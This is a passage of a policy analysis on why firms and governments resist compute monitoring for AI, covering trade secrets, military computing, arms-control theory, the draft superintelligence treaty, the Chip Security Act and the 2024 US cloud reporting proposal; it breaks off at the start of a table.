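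Outsiders know less about Anthropic. Epoch AI's main figure for its capacity at the end of 2025, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a leaked memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or capacity added late in the year might explain the gap. An official filing could settle the question, so it would interest a competitor. The memo also shows that rivals study each other's capacity closely and that their estimates can leak without a regulator's involvement.

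In late 2026 two leading developers voluntarily gave up some of this secrecy. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss across 13 of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. Every competitor could now see roughly when something had changed, though not the cause.

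Anthropic replied within a fortnight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and noted that developers rarely share such data. This exchange weakens the firms' case in one respect, because both companies accepted a commercial cost for a purpose they supported. They might not accept compulsory monitoring as readily, since here each company decided what to publish and when, and neither had to let an outsider look for anything else.

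### Whether a regulator can keep the secret

The usual reply to the firms is that governments already hold other industries' trade secrets. The US Food and Drug Administration knows how companies make their drugs, and the Environmental Protection Agency has the formulas of pesticides. A federal employee who discloses a trade secret without legal authority can be imprisoned for up to a year and must be fired. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after Congress changed the law to allow more disclosure, because it could no longer rely on that promise.

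Recent AI laws contain similar protections. A developer whose model passes the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and, on request, provide the model's training compute and parameter count. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the law to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, and must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it.

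California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but lets them redact trade secrets. A developer that redacts must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. The safety incident reports that developers file are exempt from the state's public-records law. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also lets developers redact trade secrets. None of the three laws requires a developer to publish the size of its training runs.

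Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* even criticizes recent legislation for relying too much on disclosure "behind closed doors". Firms have more reason to object when a law requires publication. Another Californian law, AB 2013, requires developers to post summaries of their training data on their websites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google complied, but xAI sued the state, citing trade secrets and free speech, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

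Confidential filing removes much of the objection to reporting totals, although readers can sometimes identify a company even when its name is withheld. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 mentioned an unnamed "AI research and deployment company" that had contributed a meaningful share of revenue through its use of cloud services. OpenAI describes itself with that phrase, and Epoch AI concluded that Nvidia very likely meant OpenAI. A reporting threshold can also reveal roughly how much computing power a model used. The European Commission must publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risks, and a model's presence on the list suggests that it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

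Hackers are a more serious problem. In 2016 they broke into the system companies use to file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The Commission later alleged that traders had made at least $4.1 million from unpublished earnings figures. In 2020 hackers stole documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine from the European Medicines Agency, and some appeared online within weeks. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the emails of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. The Commerce Department includes BIS, which would receive many of the reports that Avellar and Grunewald propose.

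Developers can be hacked too, so what matters is how much danger a regulator adds. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could create concentrated stores of information that attract attackers. An agency with usage totals from every large developer would be a better target than any single developer for someone who wanted to compare them. If those totals leaked, the firms would lose some bargaining power and perhaps some ability to surprise competitors, but the figures would be out of date within a year or two. A leak of weights would be far worse, because whoever had them could keep using the model. The comparison with drug and pesticide regulators therefore supports confidential reports much better than it supports having officials keep copies of weights, as Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio proposed.

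The legal protections also depend on who receives the information. The American criminal penalty applies to federal officers and employees. The European Commission and member states may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality. An inspector from a rival state would normally owe the firm no duty under their home law, and treaties often give inspectors immunity from the host country's courts. The inspector's home law may even require disclosure. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, obliges citizens and organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Alibaba or DeepSeek would have similar reasons to worry about an inspector who reported to Washington.

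A treaty could require inspectors to keep commercial secrets, and an international organisation could dismiss those who did not. But dismissal would not get the information back, and the firm could hardly sue the government that had received it. Technical protection may not fully solve the problem either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how confidential computing could let two parties test a model without seeing each other's private data, but expresses doubt that it would withstand every attack a state could mount.

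A firm would therefore need its government to negotiate protection for its trade secrets, as chemical companies did when states agreed to ban chemical weapons. The government would also be negotiating to protect state secrets, and it might accept more risk to the firm's training methods in exchange for closer inspection of a rival state's data centres.

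## The case that military and intelligence computing is the main obstacle

Like companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies run AI on large clusters of chips. A rival that learned enough about those clusters could use the knowledge in a war.

The best-developed argument that this is the main obstacle comes from research on arms control. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states seldom agree to stop arms races, even though an agreement would save both sides money. They attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, in which monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also reveal what a rival could exploit. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always prove its compliance by letting the other side look closely enough.

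### A minimum and a maximum level of monitoring

In their model, one state might secretly arm and the other monitors it. The level of monitoring is the probability of catching an attempt to cheat. The minimum is the lowest level that deters cheating. The maximum is the highest level at which the monitoring state would still rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or outbuild the monitored state. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

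A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Suppose a deal is worth 10 points to each state. The host would gain 30 points by cheating undetected and nothing if the monitor caught it. If p is the probability of detection, the host complies when:

10 ≥ 30 × (1 − p), so p ≥ 67%

Suppose also that perfect monitoring would reveal enough about the host's defences for the other state to gain 12 points by attacking, and that weaker monitoring would reveal proportionately less. The monitoring state keeps the deal when:

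10 ≥ 12 × p, so p ≤ 83%

Any level from 67% to 83% works. If the monitored equipment were inside a military base, and perfect monitoring were therefore worth 25 points to an attacker, the maximum would fall to 40% while the minimum stayed at 67%, so no level would satisfy both. Dividing the 20 points differently does not help, because with these numbers the maximum is always below the minimum. A larger share for the host makes it less tempted to cheat but leaves the monitoring state with less to lose by attacking.

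If monitoring revealed nothing of use to an attacker, there would be no maximum. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible in their model, however great the temptation to cheat. This does not establish that military secrecy is decisive, because the result depends partly on what the model leaves out. Coe and Vaynman treat monitoring as free, and they count information only if it changes how the two states would fare in a war or an arms race. A company's training methods would count only if losing them weakened its country. The model therefore cannot be used to judge whether governments care more about military secrets than commercial ones.

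Their historical evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programmes, the interwar years and the Cold War, which together account for almost 40% of the world's arms spending over two centuries. They chose these cases for variety, so the cases show that the trade-off recurs in very different settings, but not how often it was the main reason for failure.

States can avoid the trade-off when their own intelligence can provide the minimum monitoring required. Between the world wars, for example, spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Large data centres are about as hard to hide, so monitoring a limit on their number might require little help from the host state, but monitoring a limit on training runs would require much more.

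### Telling uses apart, and keeping them apart

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) single out two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how much else an inspector is likely to see. They classified 24 weapons technologies, counting some more than once because their properties changed over time.

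| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few barriers to a deal | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no deals |

Spacecraft moved into the dead zone as they improved. In the 1960s, military and civilian satellites looked different from each other and did only a few jobs, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on a list of banned anti-satellite weapons. The armed forces and many industries had also come to depend on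 satellites. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that the disclosures needed to verify a ban could "create an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are as hard to tell apart as those of spacecraft, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But reactors and enrichment plants are separate from other military activity, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or ships.

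Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, and they call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable. Their forecast is weaker evidence against compute monitoring than it seems. Their data exclude components such as microprocessors, as well as technologies that only improve other weapons, so nothing in the data closely resembles an AI chip. The forecast is also about AI systems whose military purpose is hidden in their code. Under a treaty that banned every training run above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know whether a run was military or civilian. They would only need to measure its size or show that the chips were doing something else. Integration would still be a problem, because the chips could be located near secret work or used for it.

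Vaynman and Volpe also assume, but do not test, that governments care most about protecting their armed forces and then about their economic power. Politics can change how much risk a government will take. In a later book, Vaynman argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements between adversaries possible, some with light monitoring and others with intensive verification.

### A data centre with commercial, intelligence and military users

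Daley (2026) applies both theories to AI in *Proving the Negative*, an article for the defence website War on the Rocks. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. Daley assumes both governments value the warning enough to accept some intrusion.

A large training cluster is conspicuous, like a missile silo, and its chips come from a few suppliers, but the same cluster may serve a chatbot company, an intelligence agency and a weapons programme. Daley points out that the records a monitor would need to confirm the size of a training run could also show how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings support national-security work.

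Even narrow reports can reveal more when someone collects many of them. A series of usage totals may show when a laboratory runs its experiments, and a record of outages may show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can combine these with satellite pictures, hiring notices and records of chip shipments, and can keep the data until it has better software for analysing it. The host therefore has to guess what a future AI system could work out from today's reports.

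Daley concludes that better analysis can make agreement harder. A host that fears what a rival will infer hands over less data, and the rival, now less sure of compliance, asks for more access. This may happen, but it doesn't have to, because better software also lets a monitor catch cheating with less data and therefore less access. In the numerical example, the outcome depends on whether the attacker's gain rises faster than the chance of detection, which nobody has measured for AI clusters.

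Governments can reduce the problem by keeping secret work in separate buildings. Amazon, for instance, runs data centres for classified American work that have no connection to the public internet. With secret work kept elsewhere, inspectors could visit a commercial site with less risk to state secrets, but the separate sites would be much more sensitive because everything in them would be secret.

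### What an inspector could learn from a state's own computers

The existence of a government computer is often public. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, was for a time officially the world's fastest supercomputer, and the laboratory advertises it. El Capitan is mainly used to simulate nuclear weapons, which is how American laboratories have checked that ageing warheads would still work since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. The simulations are secret, and an inspector who reran a sample of them could learn about the design of a warhead. Even the timing and size of the jobs might suggest that the laboratory was developing a new warhead.

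The content of intelligence work is just as sensitive. An agency might use AI to translate intercepted calls or search satellite images for missile launchers. The inputs would show whom it was listening to and which places it was watching. They could also reveal the source of the material, such as a tapped cable or a compromised phone network, which the target could then close off.

A ministry's computing capacity is sensitive even if inspectors never see the work its chips do. A rival that knows how many chips the ministry has, and how many are idle, can estimate how much analysis it could do in a crisis. A sudden rise in use might reveal preparations for a military operation. Governments also hide shortages. Britain resisted arms inspections in the early 1930s partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, and a state with few working AI chips might have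 the same reason to keep inspectors out.

Finally, an inspection can reveal how to disable a site. Satellites may already have found the building, but an inspector could learn which cable carries most of the power, whether the cooling has a backup and how staff update the software. Vaynman and Volpe note that inspection data can inform plans to bomb a facility in wartime or sabotage it in peacetime. Commercial data centres face the same danger if the armed forces depend on them.

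### National-security exclusions in AI law

Lawmakers have mostly left this computing unregulated. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", and this exclusion covers private contractors as well as public agencies. According to the Act's preamble, the Act still applies to a system that also has a civilian or law-enforcement purpose. In a shared data centre, the exclusion would therefore depend on each system's purpose and would not cover the whole building. The Act's duties on large models apply to those who put a model on the EU market, so a defence ministry that trained one for its own use would normally have nothing to report.

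The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes defence but lets each government choose whether to apply it to national security activities. Under Article 3, "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention". A party "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and its own democratic institutions.

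These exclusions are weaker evidence of fear about AI secrets than they may seem. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute already excluded national defence from its remit in almost the same words, and the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Even without them, neither AI law would have sent a rival's inspectors into a military base. The exclusions do show that governments expect to keep military AI out of general rules, even when the monitor would be a friendly regulator.

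### Why an exemption can defeat a limit on computing

A military exemption does little harm to a law about the safety of commercial products, because a customer who buys a chatbot is no less safe if the army's systems follow different rules. It does much more damage to an agreement that limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model.

El Capitan has about 44,500 processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, lists all supercomputers among the clusters that need monitoring. At 30% of its peak speed, El Capitan could reach that limit in about 21 hours.

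Exempting even a small share of the world's AI chips would leave many unmonitored. If governments exempted 1% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI has counted, about 202,000 would escape monitoring. Even if each were as fast as an H100, together they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 19 days. The drafters make a similar point about chips sold before monitoring began, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

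The effects would also spread beyond the exempt site. A state could move a civilian developer's staff into a military building, train a model there and copy the weights to ordinary data centres. Its rival would know this and might do the same as a precaution. Because each government decides what counts as military, it could widen the exemption to cover more computing power whenever it wanted.

A capped exemption would be safer. Each state could keep a fixed number of uninspected chips, and monitors would check deliveries from the factories to make sure the number did not grow. But the cap would have to be very low. A state could keep only about 107 H100s if a secret run of 10^24 FLOP, at the same 30% of peak speed, had to take at least a year. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP, the cap could be a hundred times as high, but that would still be less than a quarter of El Capitan.

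Coe and Vaynman defend a similar exemption in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but little monitoring of military bases. They argue that imperfect monitoring may be enough to support a deal. The comparison is only partly encouraging for AI, because a country cannot build a nuclear bomb at a military base without uranium or plutonium from plants that inspectors can watch, whereas a military data centre that already has its chips needs little more from outside than electricity.

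### How the draft superintelligence treaty would handle military sites

The draft treaty has no military exemption. Under Article VII, sensitive sites could have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. The drafters recognise that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, and that special treatment might look unfair to other parties. They still insist on some way to confirm that these sites are not training banned models.

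The lighter treatment applies only to checks on how the chips are used. Within 120 days, each state would still have to give the treaty's technical body a register of all its clusters above the limit of 16 H100s, including their locations, chip types and quantities, serial numbers and interconnections. The state would have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A defence ministry could perhaps keep its simulations private, but it would have to disclose the location and capacity of its clusters above the limit.

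The technical body would have to take precautions to protect "commercial, industrial, security, and state secrets". But it would also have to pass everything it received or produced to the United States and China, and the draft expressly forbids it to filter or withhold anything. China would therefore receive the full American register, and both powers would receive those of countries such as India and France. To get around the trade-off, Coe and Vaynman suggest the opposite arrangement, in which a neutral monitor sees everything but tells the other side only whether the host is complying. They add that the host must trust the monitor to keep out the host's rival, and that the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspectors in Iraq.

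The draft treaty also gives its members a reason to study one another's weak points, because a state could, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military force to stop the development of superintelligence. The drafters see an advantage in gathering chips in known places, where they are easier to disable. This might deter cheating, but a rival could use the same information in a war that had nothing to do with AI. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the information raises the value of an attack and so lowers the maximum level of monitoring that a host can safely accept.

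If a state suspected a hidden site, it could ask for a challenge inspection, on these terms:

- The request must rest on credible information, and the treaty's Executive Council must approve it by consensus.
- The host must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch it and search people and vehicles that leave.
- Both the host and the state that made the request must approve the inspectors.
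- Inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty.
- No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

The Executive Council would at first consist of only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. This veto would protect their secrets well, but neither country could force an inspection of the sites it worried about most. Other countries would have no veto unless they joined the council.

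The drafters rely on spying and whistleblowers to fill the gap, though they note that intelligence agencies may be unable to see inside military facilities. Whistleblower protection would cover public officials and contractors who reported concealed chips to the technical body or directly to another government. The treaty would cancel any contract that bound them to silence, forbid their own state from prosecuting them and require other members to offer them asylum. It would therefore protect an officer who told a rival power about a secret military data centre, an act that most countries punish as espionage.

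## The case that secrecy is not the main reason for resistance

Some firms and governments would resist monitoring even if it revealed nothing. A chipmaker might lose customers, and a state that expects to win an arms race might have to slow down. Both have a reason to cite privacy and confidentiality instead, because legislators sympathise more readily with those concerns than with a wish to sell more chips. Sceptics therefore suspect that those who object on grounds of secrecy often have other motives.

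Sceptics of the secrecy explanation draw much of their evidence from the fight over an American bill, the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. It would require exported AI chips to have a safeguard that shows whether anyone has diverted them to countries such as China. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among site audits, location signals and other methods. A location check reveals very little, yet trade groups for the chip and technology industries have strongly opposed the bill. Sceptics take this as a sign that the groups have another motive.

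### Four rival explanations

The most common explanation for the resistance is lost sales, and the harshest version is that companies would lose sales to smugglers. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, points out that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, or roughly 4 to 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the closest financial year. But Nvidia could not meet demand in 2024, so it could probably have sold most of those chips to other buyers. The motive would be stronger when servers go unsold, as some did in late 2026.

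The milder version of this argument is that monitoring could drive away honest customers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* argues that Nvidia sees tracking and hidden access to its chips as one problem, because either could make overseas buyers distrust its products. Trade groups openly raise similar concerns. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council warns, in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, that Chinese firms would advertise their products as "tracking-free". He also calls allies' existing worries about the privacy of American technology "unfounded". The trade group TechNet argues that the mere perception of American visibility could reduce market share, even if nobody gained access to users' data. If so, monitoring could hurt sales without exposing anything important. An agreement that also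 bound Chinese chipmakers would remove most of this disadvantage, though it would not protect any secrets.

Compliance cost is a weaker explanation, at least for location checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to "complex, costly, and unproven" features. However, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the software update would cost under $1 million and that a worldwide network of servers to time the chips' replies would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The first year would cost at most about $13.5 million, or 2% of the $700 million that designing one leading-edge chip may cost. Audits, legal work and record-keeping would add to this, but CSIS concludes that technical cost is not the companies' main worry.

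The association also called the technology "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. He says Nvidia put nothing in writing.

Cost matters more when monitoring is intrusive. If an inspection stopped 10,000 H100s for a day, the owner would lose about $660,000 in rent at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. Money or a longer deadline could resolve such an objection.

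Governments, like firms, want to keep a lead over their rivals. Senator Tim Scott opened a hearing on export controls on 3 December 2026 by saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He added, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A government that believes this has a reason to reject any limit on its own training runs, even if inspectors would keep its secrets. It also has a reason to support monitoring of its rivals, and Scott wanted much stricter control of exported American chips. Scott was not discussing a treaty, so his speech is evidence that the motive exists but only weak evidence that it would block an agreement.

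In the numerical example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal was worth 10 points to each state. A state that expected to gain 15 points by racing ahead would refuse the deal even if monitoring revealed no secrets, unless its rival gave it a larger share of the combined 20 points. The model allows for such a bargain, but it would be hard to strike with a government that thinks only one side can win.

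Monitoring could also slow the leader down directly. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, argues that extra components and processing would make American chips slightly less efficient and help adversaries close the gap. The effect would depend on the design. The CAIS Action Fund says location checks would need only a software update.

The last explanation is fear of control by others. The main concerns are that whoever holds a kill switch might turn the chips off, that a hacker might take over the switch and sabotage them, and that a buyer might come to depend on a foreign government's goodwill. Chipmakers and foreign buyers both raise these concerns. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over claims that one of its chips could be tracked or disabled remotely, which Nvidia denied. CSIS compares the buyers' position to that of Spain, Portugal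 and Switzerland, which have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter jet, partly because its software might give the US government some control over it.

### Being seen and being controlled

A chip that reports its position can do harm only through what somebody learns, so encryption, redaction and confidential reports may answer the objection to it. These protections do not address the objection to a chip that someone else can switch off, because switching it off can shut down a hospital or an army's computers even if nobody learns anything about them.

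Some mechanisms control how chips are used with almost no monitoring. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes two that the research organisation RAND proposed in January 2024. In one, a chip could do only a set amount of processing before its user had to renew a licence. In the other, the manufacturer would restrict which other chips a chip could communicate with. The table compares these mechanisms with kinds of monitoring.

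| Mechanism | What an outsider learns | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal | The chip's identity and rough position | Nothing to the chip itself |
| Workload verification | Something about what the chips compute | Nothing to the chips themselves |
| Renewable licence | Roughly how much the chip has computed | Stop the chip by refusing to renew |
| Limit on connections | Almost nothing | Prevent the owner from building a large cluster |
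| Remote shutdown | Almost nothing | Turn the chip off |

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rests partly on this distinction. The company accepts software that monitors a chip's performance and reports faults if the user knows about it and agrees. It rejects a built-in kill switch, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Taken literally, that is an objection to control, and it does not rule out a location check that the owner runs.

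Nvidia blurs the distinction when it cites the Clipper chip, an American encryption device of 1993, as a warning against kill switches. The Clipper chip gave the authorities a built-in way to read encrypted communications, so it mainly threatened secrecy. It is a good precedent for the danger of secret access, since a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the design within a year. But it offers little evidence about how buyers would react to a chip that only reported its location.

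Sponsors of chip tracking helped link the fear of being tracked to the fear of having chips disabled. In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act does not require a kill switch, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes a clause that rules out reading it as requiring one. But the Senate version would have officials study ways to alter how illegally acquired chips work. A buyer could reasonably accept a location check and still worry that a later software update would interfere with how the chips work.

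Under a treaty, a state's concern about secrecy would be harder to separate from its opposition to the limit itself. The draft superintelligence treaty pairs its monitoring with remote shutdown and, as a last resort, force. A state that reported its chips honestly would be helping others enforce a limit against it. It might therefore resist monitoring even if its data centers held no military secrets.

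### Why self-interest does not settle the matter

An objection can be sincere and also serve the objector's interests. A trade secret is valuable by definition, so any company that defends one is also defending its financial interests. A state that hides its computing capacity may likewise want to protect its lead over rivals as well as its soldiers.

Secrecy can cause lost sales. Suppose a defence ministry in the Gulf refuses to buy tracked chips because Washington could count them. The chipmaker would object to tracking because it lost a sale, but the ministry would have refused in order to protect a state secret. Flynn may be right that many buyers' fears are unfounded, but this ministry's fear would be justified. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a similar danger for the United States, where the same chips may be used in military systems. Hackers who broke the tracking mechanism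 might be able to locate those chips.

Supporters of monitoring have interests too. Six firms that sell tracking technology endorsed the Chip Security Act in June 2026, according to OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026). They argued that verification would help chipmakers sell more, as ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* reports. They would profit from the bill, but they may still be right. A more useful test of how much secrecy matters is what objectors do when it conflicts with their other interests.

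### Four tests of an objection

Four questions help to separate the motives:

1. Does the objection weaken when someone guarantees confidentiality?
2. Does it vary with what the objector stands to gain or lose, while the exposure stays the same?
3. Does the objector already accept equal exposure to auditors, investors or customers?
4. Does the objector ask for protections, or for the government to abandon monitoring?

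A guarantee of confidentiality should matter a great deal to someone who fears exposure but very little to someone who fears lost sales or a remote switch. The Chip Security Act offers a partial guarantee. According to the CAIS Action Fund, companies would keep the location data and notify officials only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Even a perfect guarantee would not answer TechNet's argument about perception unless foreign governments believed it.

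But a company may still object because it doubts the promise of confidentiality. After the 2023 hack of the Commerce Secretary's emails, it could reasonably refuse to trust the Commerce Department with a secret. Continued opposition therefore does not prove that secrecy was a pretext, and if it was, the real motive would still be unknown. If opposition fades, the reason may be another part of the same compromise, such as a longer deadline.

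Comparing objectors with different stakes works best when they would disclose the same things. If two cloud companies had identical chips and had to file identical reports, but only the one that earned half its revenue abroad objected, lost sales would be a likelier explanation than secrecy. The six tracking firms are a poor comparison with Nvidia because they have little to disclose. Comparing one company at two dates may work better. Nvidia expanded its own chip tracking in November 2026, the day before Congress questioned its chief executive, when it had more to lose by resisting.

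However, developers are rarely equally exposed, because the same usage total reveals more about some than about others. Firms with the most revenue at risk often have the most valuable secrets, and states with the strongest AI programmes often have the most to hide. When those with more at stake are also more exposed, this test cannot show whether the stake or the exposure caused their objection.

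The data companies already collect or disclose can reveal a double standard in objections to location checks. Flynn accepts that companies have "valid commercial reasons" to verify where chips are, but objects to a government mandate. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Alphabet, Google's parent company, tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. The CAIS Action Fund says chip operators also record each chip's power use, which could reveal training schedules, and argues that a location accurate to about 50 miles is much less sensitive.

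The comparison shows that companies find tracking useful and that the technology can be tolerable, but not that they should accept a government as the recipient of the data. Alphabet exposes nothing to outsiders when it tracks its own chips, and neither does an operator that reads its own power meters. An outside auditor usually has a contract that forbids disclosure, and the company can sue the auditor or hire another one, but it can do neither with a foreign intelligence service. The comparison is fair only if the recipients could misuse the information in similar ways.

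The alternative an objector proposes is often the best evidence of its motive. Someone who mainly wants to protect secrets might ask for fewer details, earlier deletion or penalties for leaks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) offered one such alternative, letting an American company that kept secure control of its chips certify that it still had them all. Flynn instead asks Congress to drop the tracking requirement and give BIS more money and staff. More staff could mean more inspections, which reveal far more than a location signal. That preference is hard to explain by fear of exposure. It makes more sense if inspections would fall on a few suspects, while a tracking rule would affect the reputation of every American chip.

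Yet a demand to abandon monitoring may reflect a real concern about secrecy if no protection is good enough. A developer asked to hand over its weights, for instance, could reasonably refuse. The demand may also be a negotiating position from a company that would accept less. Requests for protection are just as ambiguous, since a firm or a state can ask for so many exemptions that the monitoring no longer works.

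## What objections to US reporting rules show

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they can enforce it. The comments are public, so anyone can compare companies' and campaigners' objections with the alternatives they asked for. For compute monitoring, the fullest record comes from a January 2024 Commerce Department proposal that would have required cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report large training runs.

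### The January 2024 proposal

On his last full day in office in January 2021, President Trump ordered the department to write rules on customer identification, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 added the duty to report on training. BIS put both duties into one draft, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

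The draft applied to "infrastructure as a service", which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined as any service, even a free trial, that provides processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources and lets customers run software of their choice. Most of the services this covered have nothing to do with AI chips. The definition expressly included content delivery networks (which keep copies of web pages close to readers), proxy services (which relay a user's traffic) and domain name resolution (which turns a web address into a numerical one), though it left out domain name registration.

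Providers would have collected the name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections) of every customer and of anyone who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have had to verify the identity of any who were foreign, and keep the records for two years after an account closed or fell out of use. BIS left out national identity numbers after earlier comments persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Most of the records would have stayed with the provider. The government would have received a description of the provider's procedures and figures such as the number of foreign customers whose identity the provider had failed to verify.

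The reports on training runs would have gone to BIS itself, within 15 days. Besides the customer's personal and payment details, each report would have given:

- the estimated number of operations in the run, and its start and end dates;
- the training practices, including the model of AI chip;
- the policies for protecting the weights;
- any security breach in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code.

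BIS had not yet decided which models the reporting duty would cover and planned to publish the technical criteria later. A provider would have had to report any deal that "could result" in a foreigner training such a model. One of the draft's examples was an American company that invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits. Providers could have been exempted from the identification duty by running an approved programme against abuse of their services, but the draft offered no exemption from the AI reports.

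On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden order, which removed the basis for the AI reports. His own 2021 order remained in force, so the Commerce Department could still have issued the identification rule. In AGORA, a database of AI laws, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, with text from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed but not final.

### Who objected, and to what

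BIS received nearly 500 comments, according to Friedman in *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*. An earlier notice on the 2021 order had drawn 21 comments. The table covers six of the nearly 500, chosen because the commenters had posted them online, so its proportions may not hold for the rest.

Three of the six came from technology trade associations. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) represents web hosts, cloud companies and domain registrars, most of them small or medium-sized. SIIA (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association, has nearly 400 members, and NetChoice (2024) represents large online businesses. Voci (2024) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, wrote *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, and the Consumer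 Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group, wrote *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024).

| Comment | Personal privacy | Commercial confidentiality | Cost | Lost foreign business | Ineffectiveness | Leading demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
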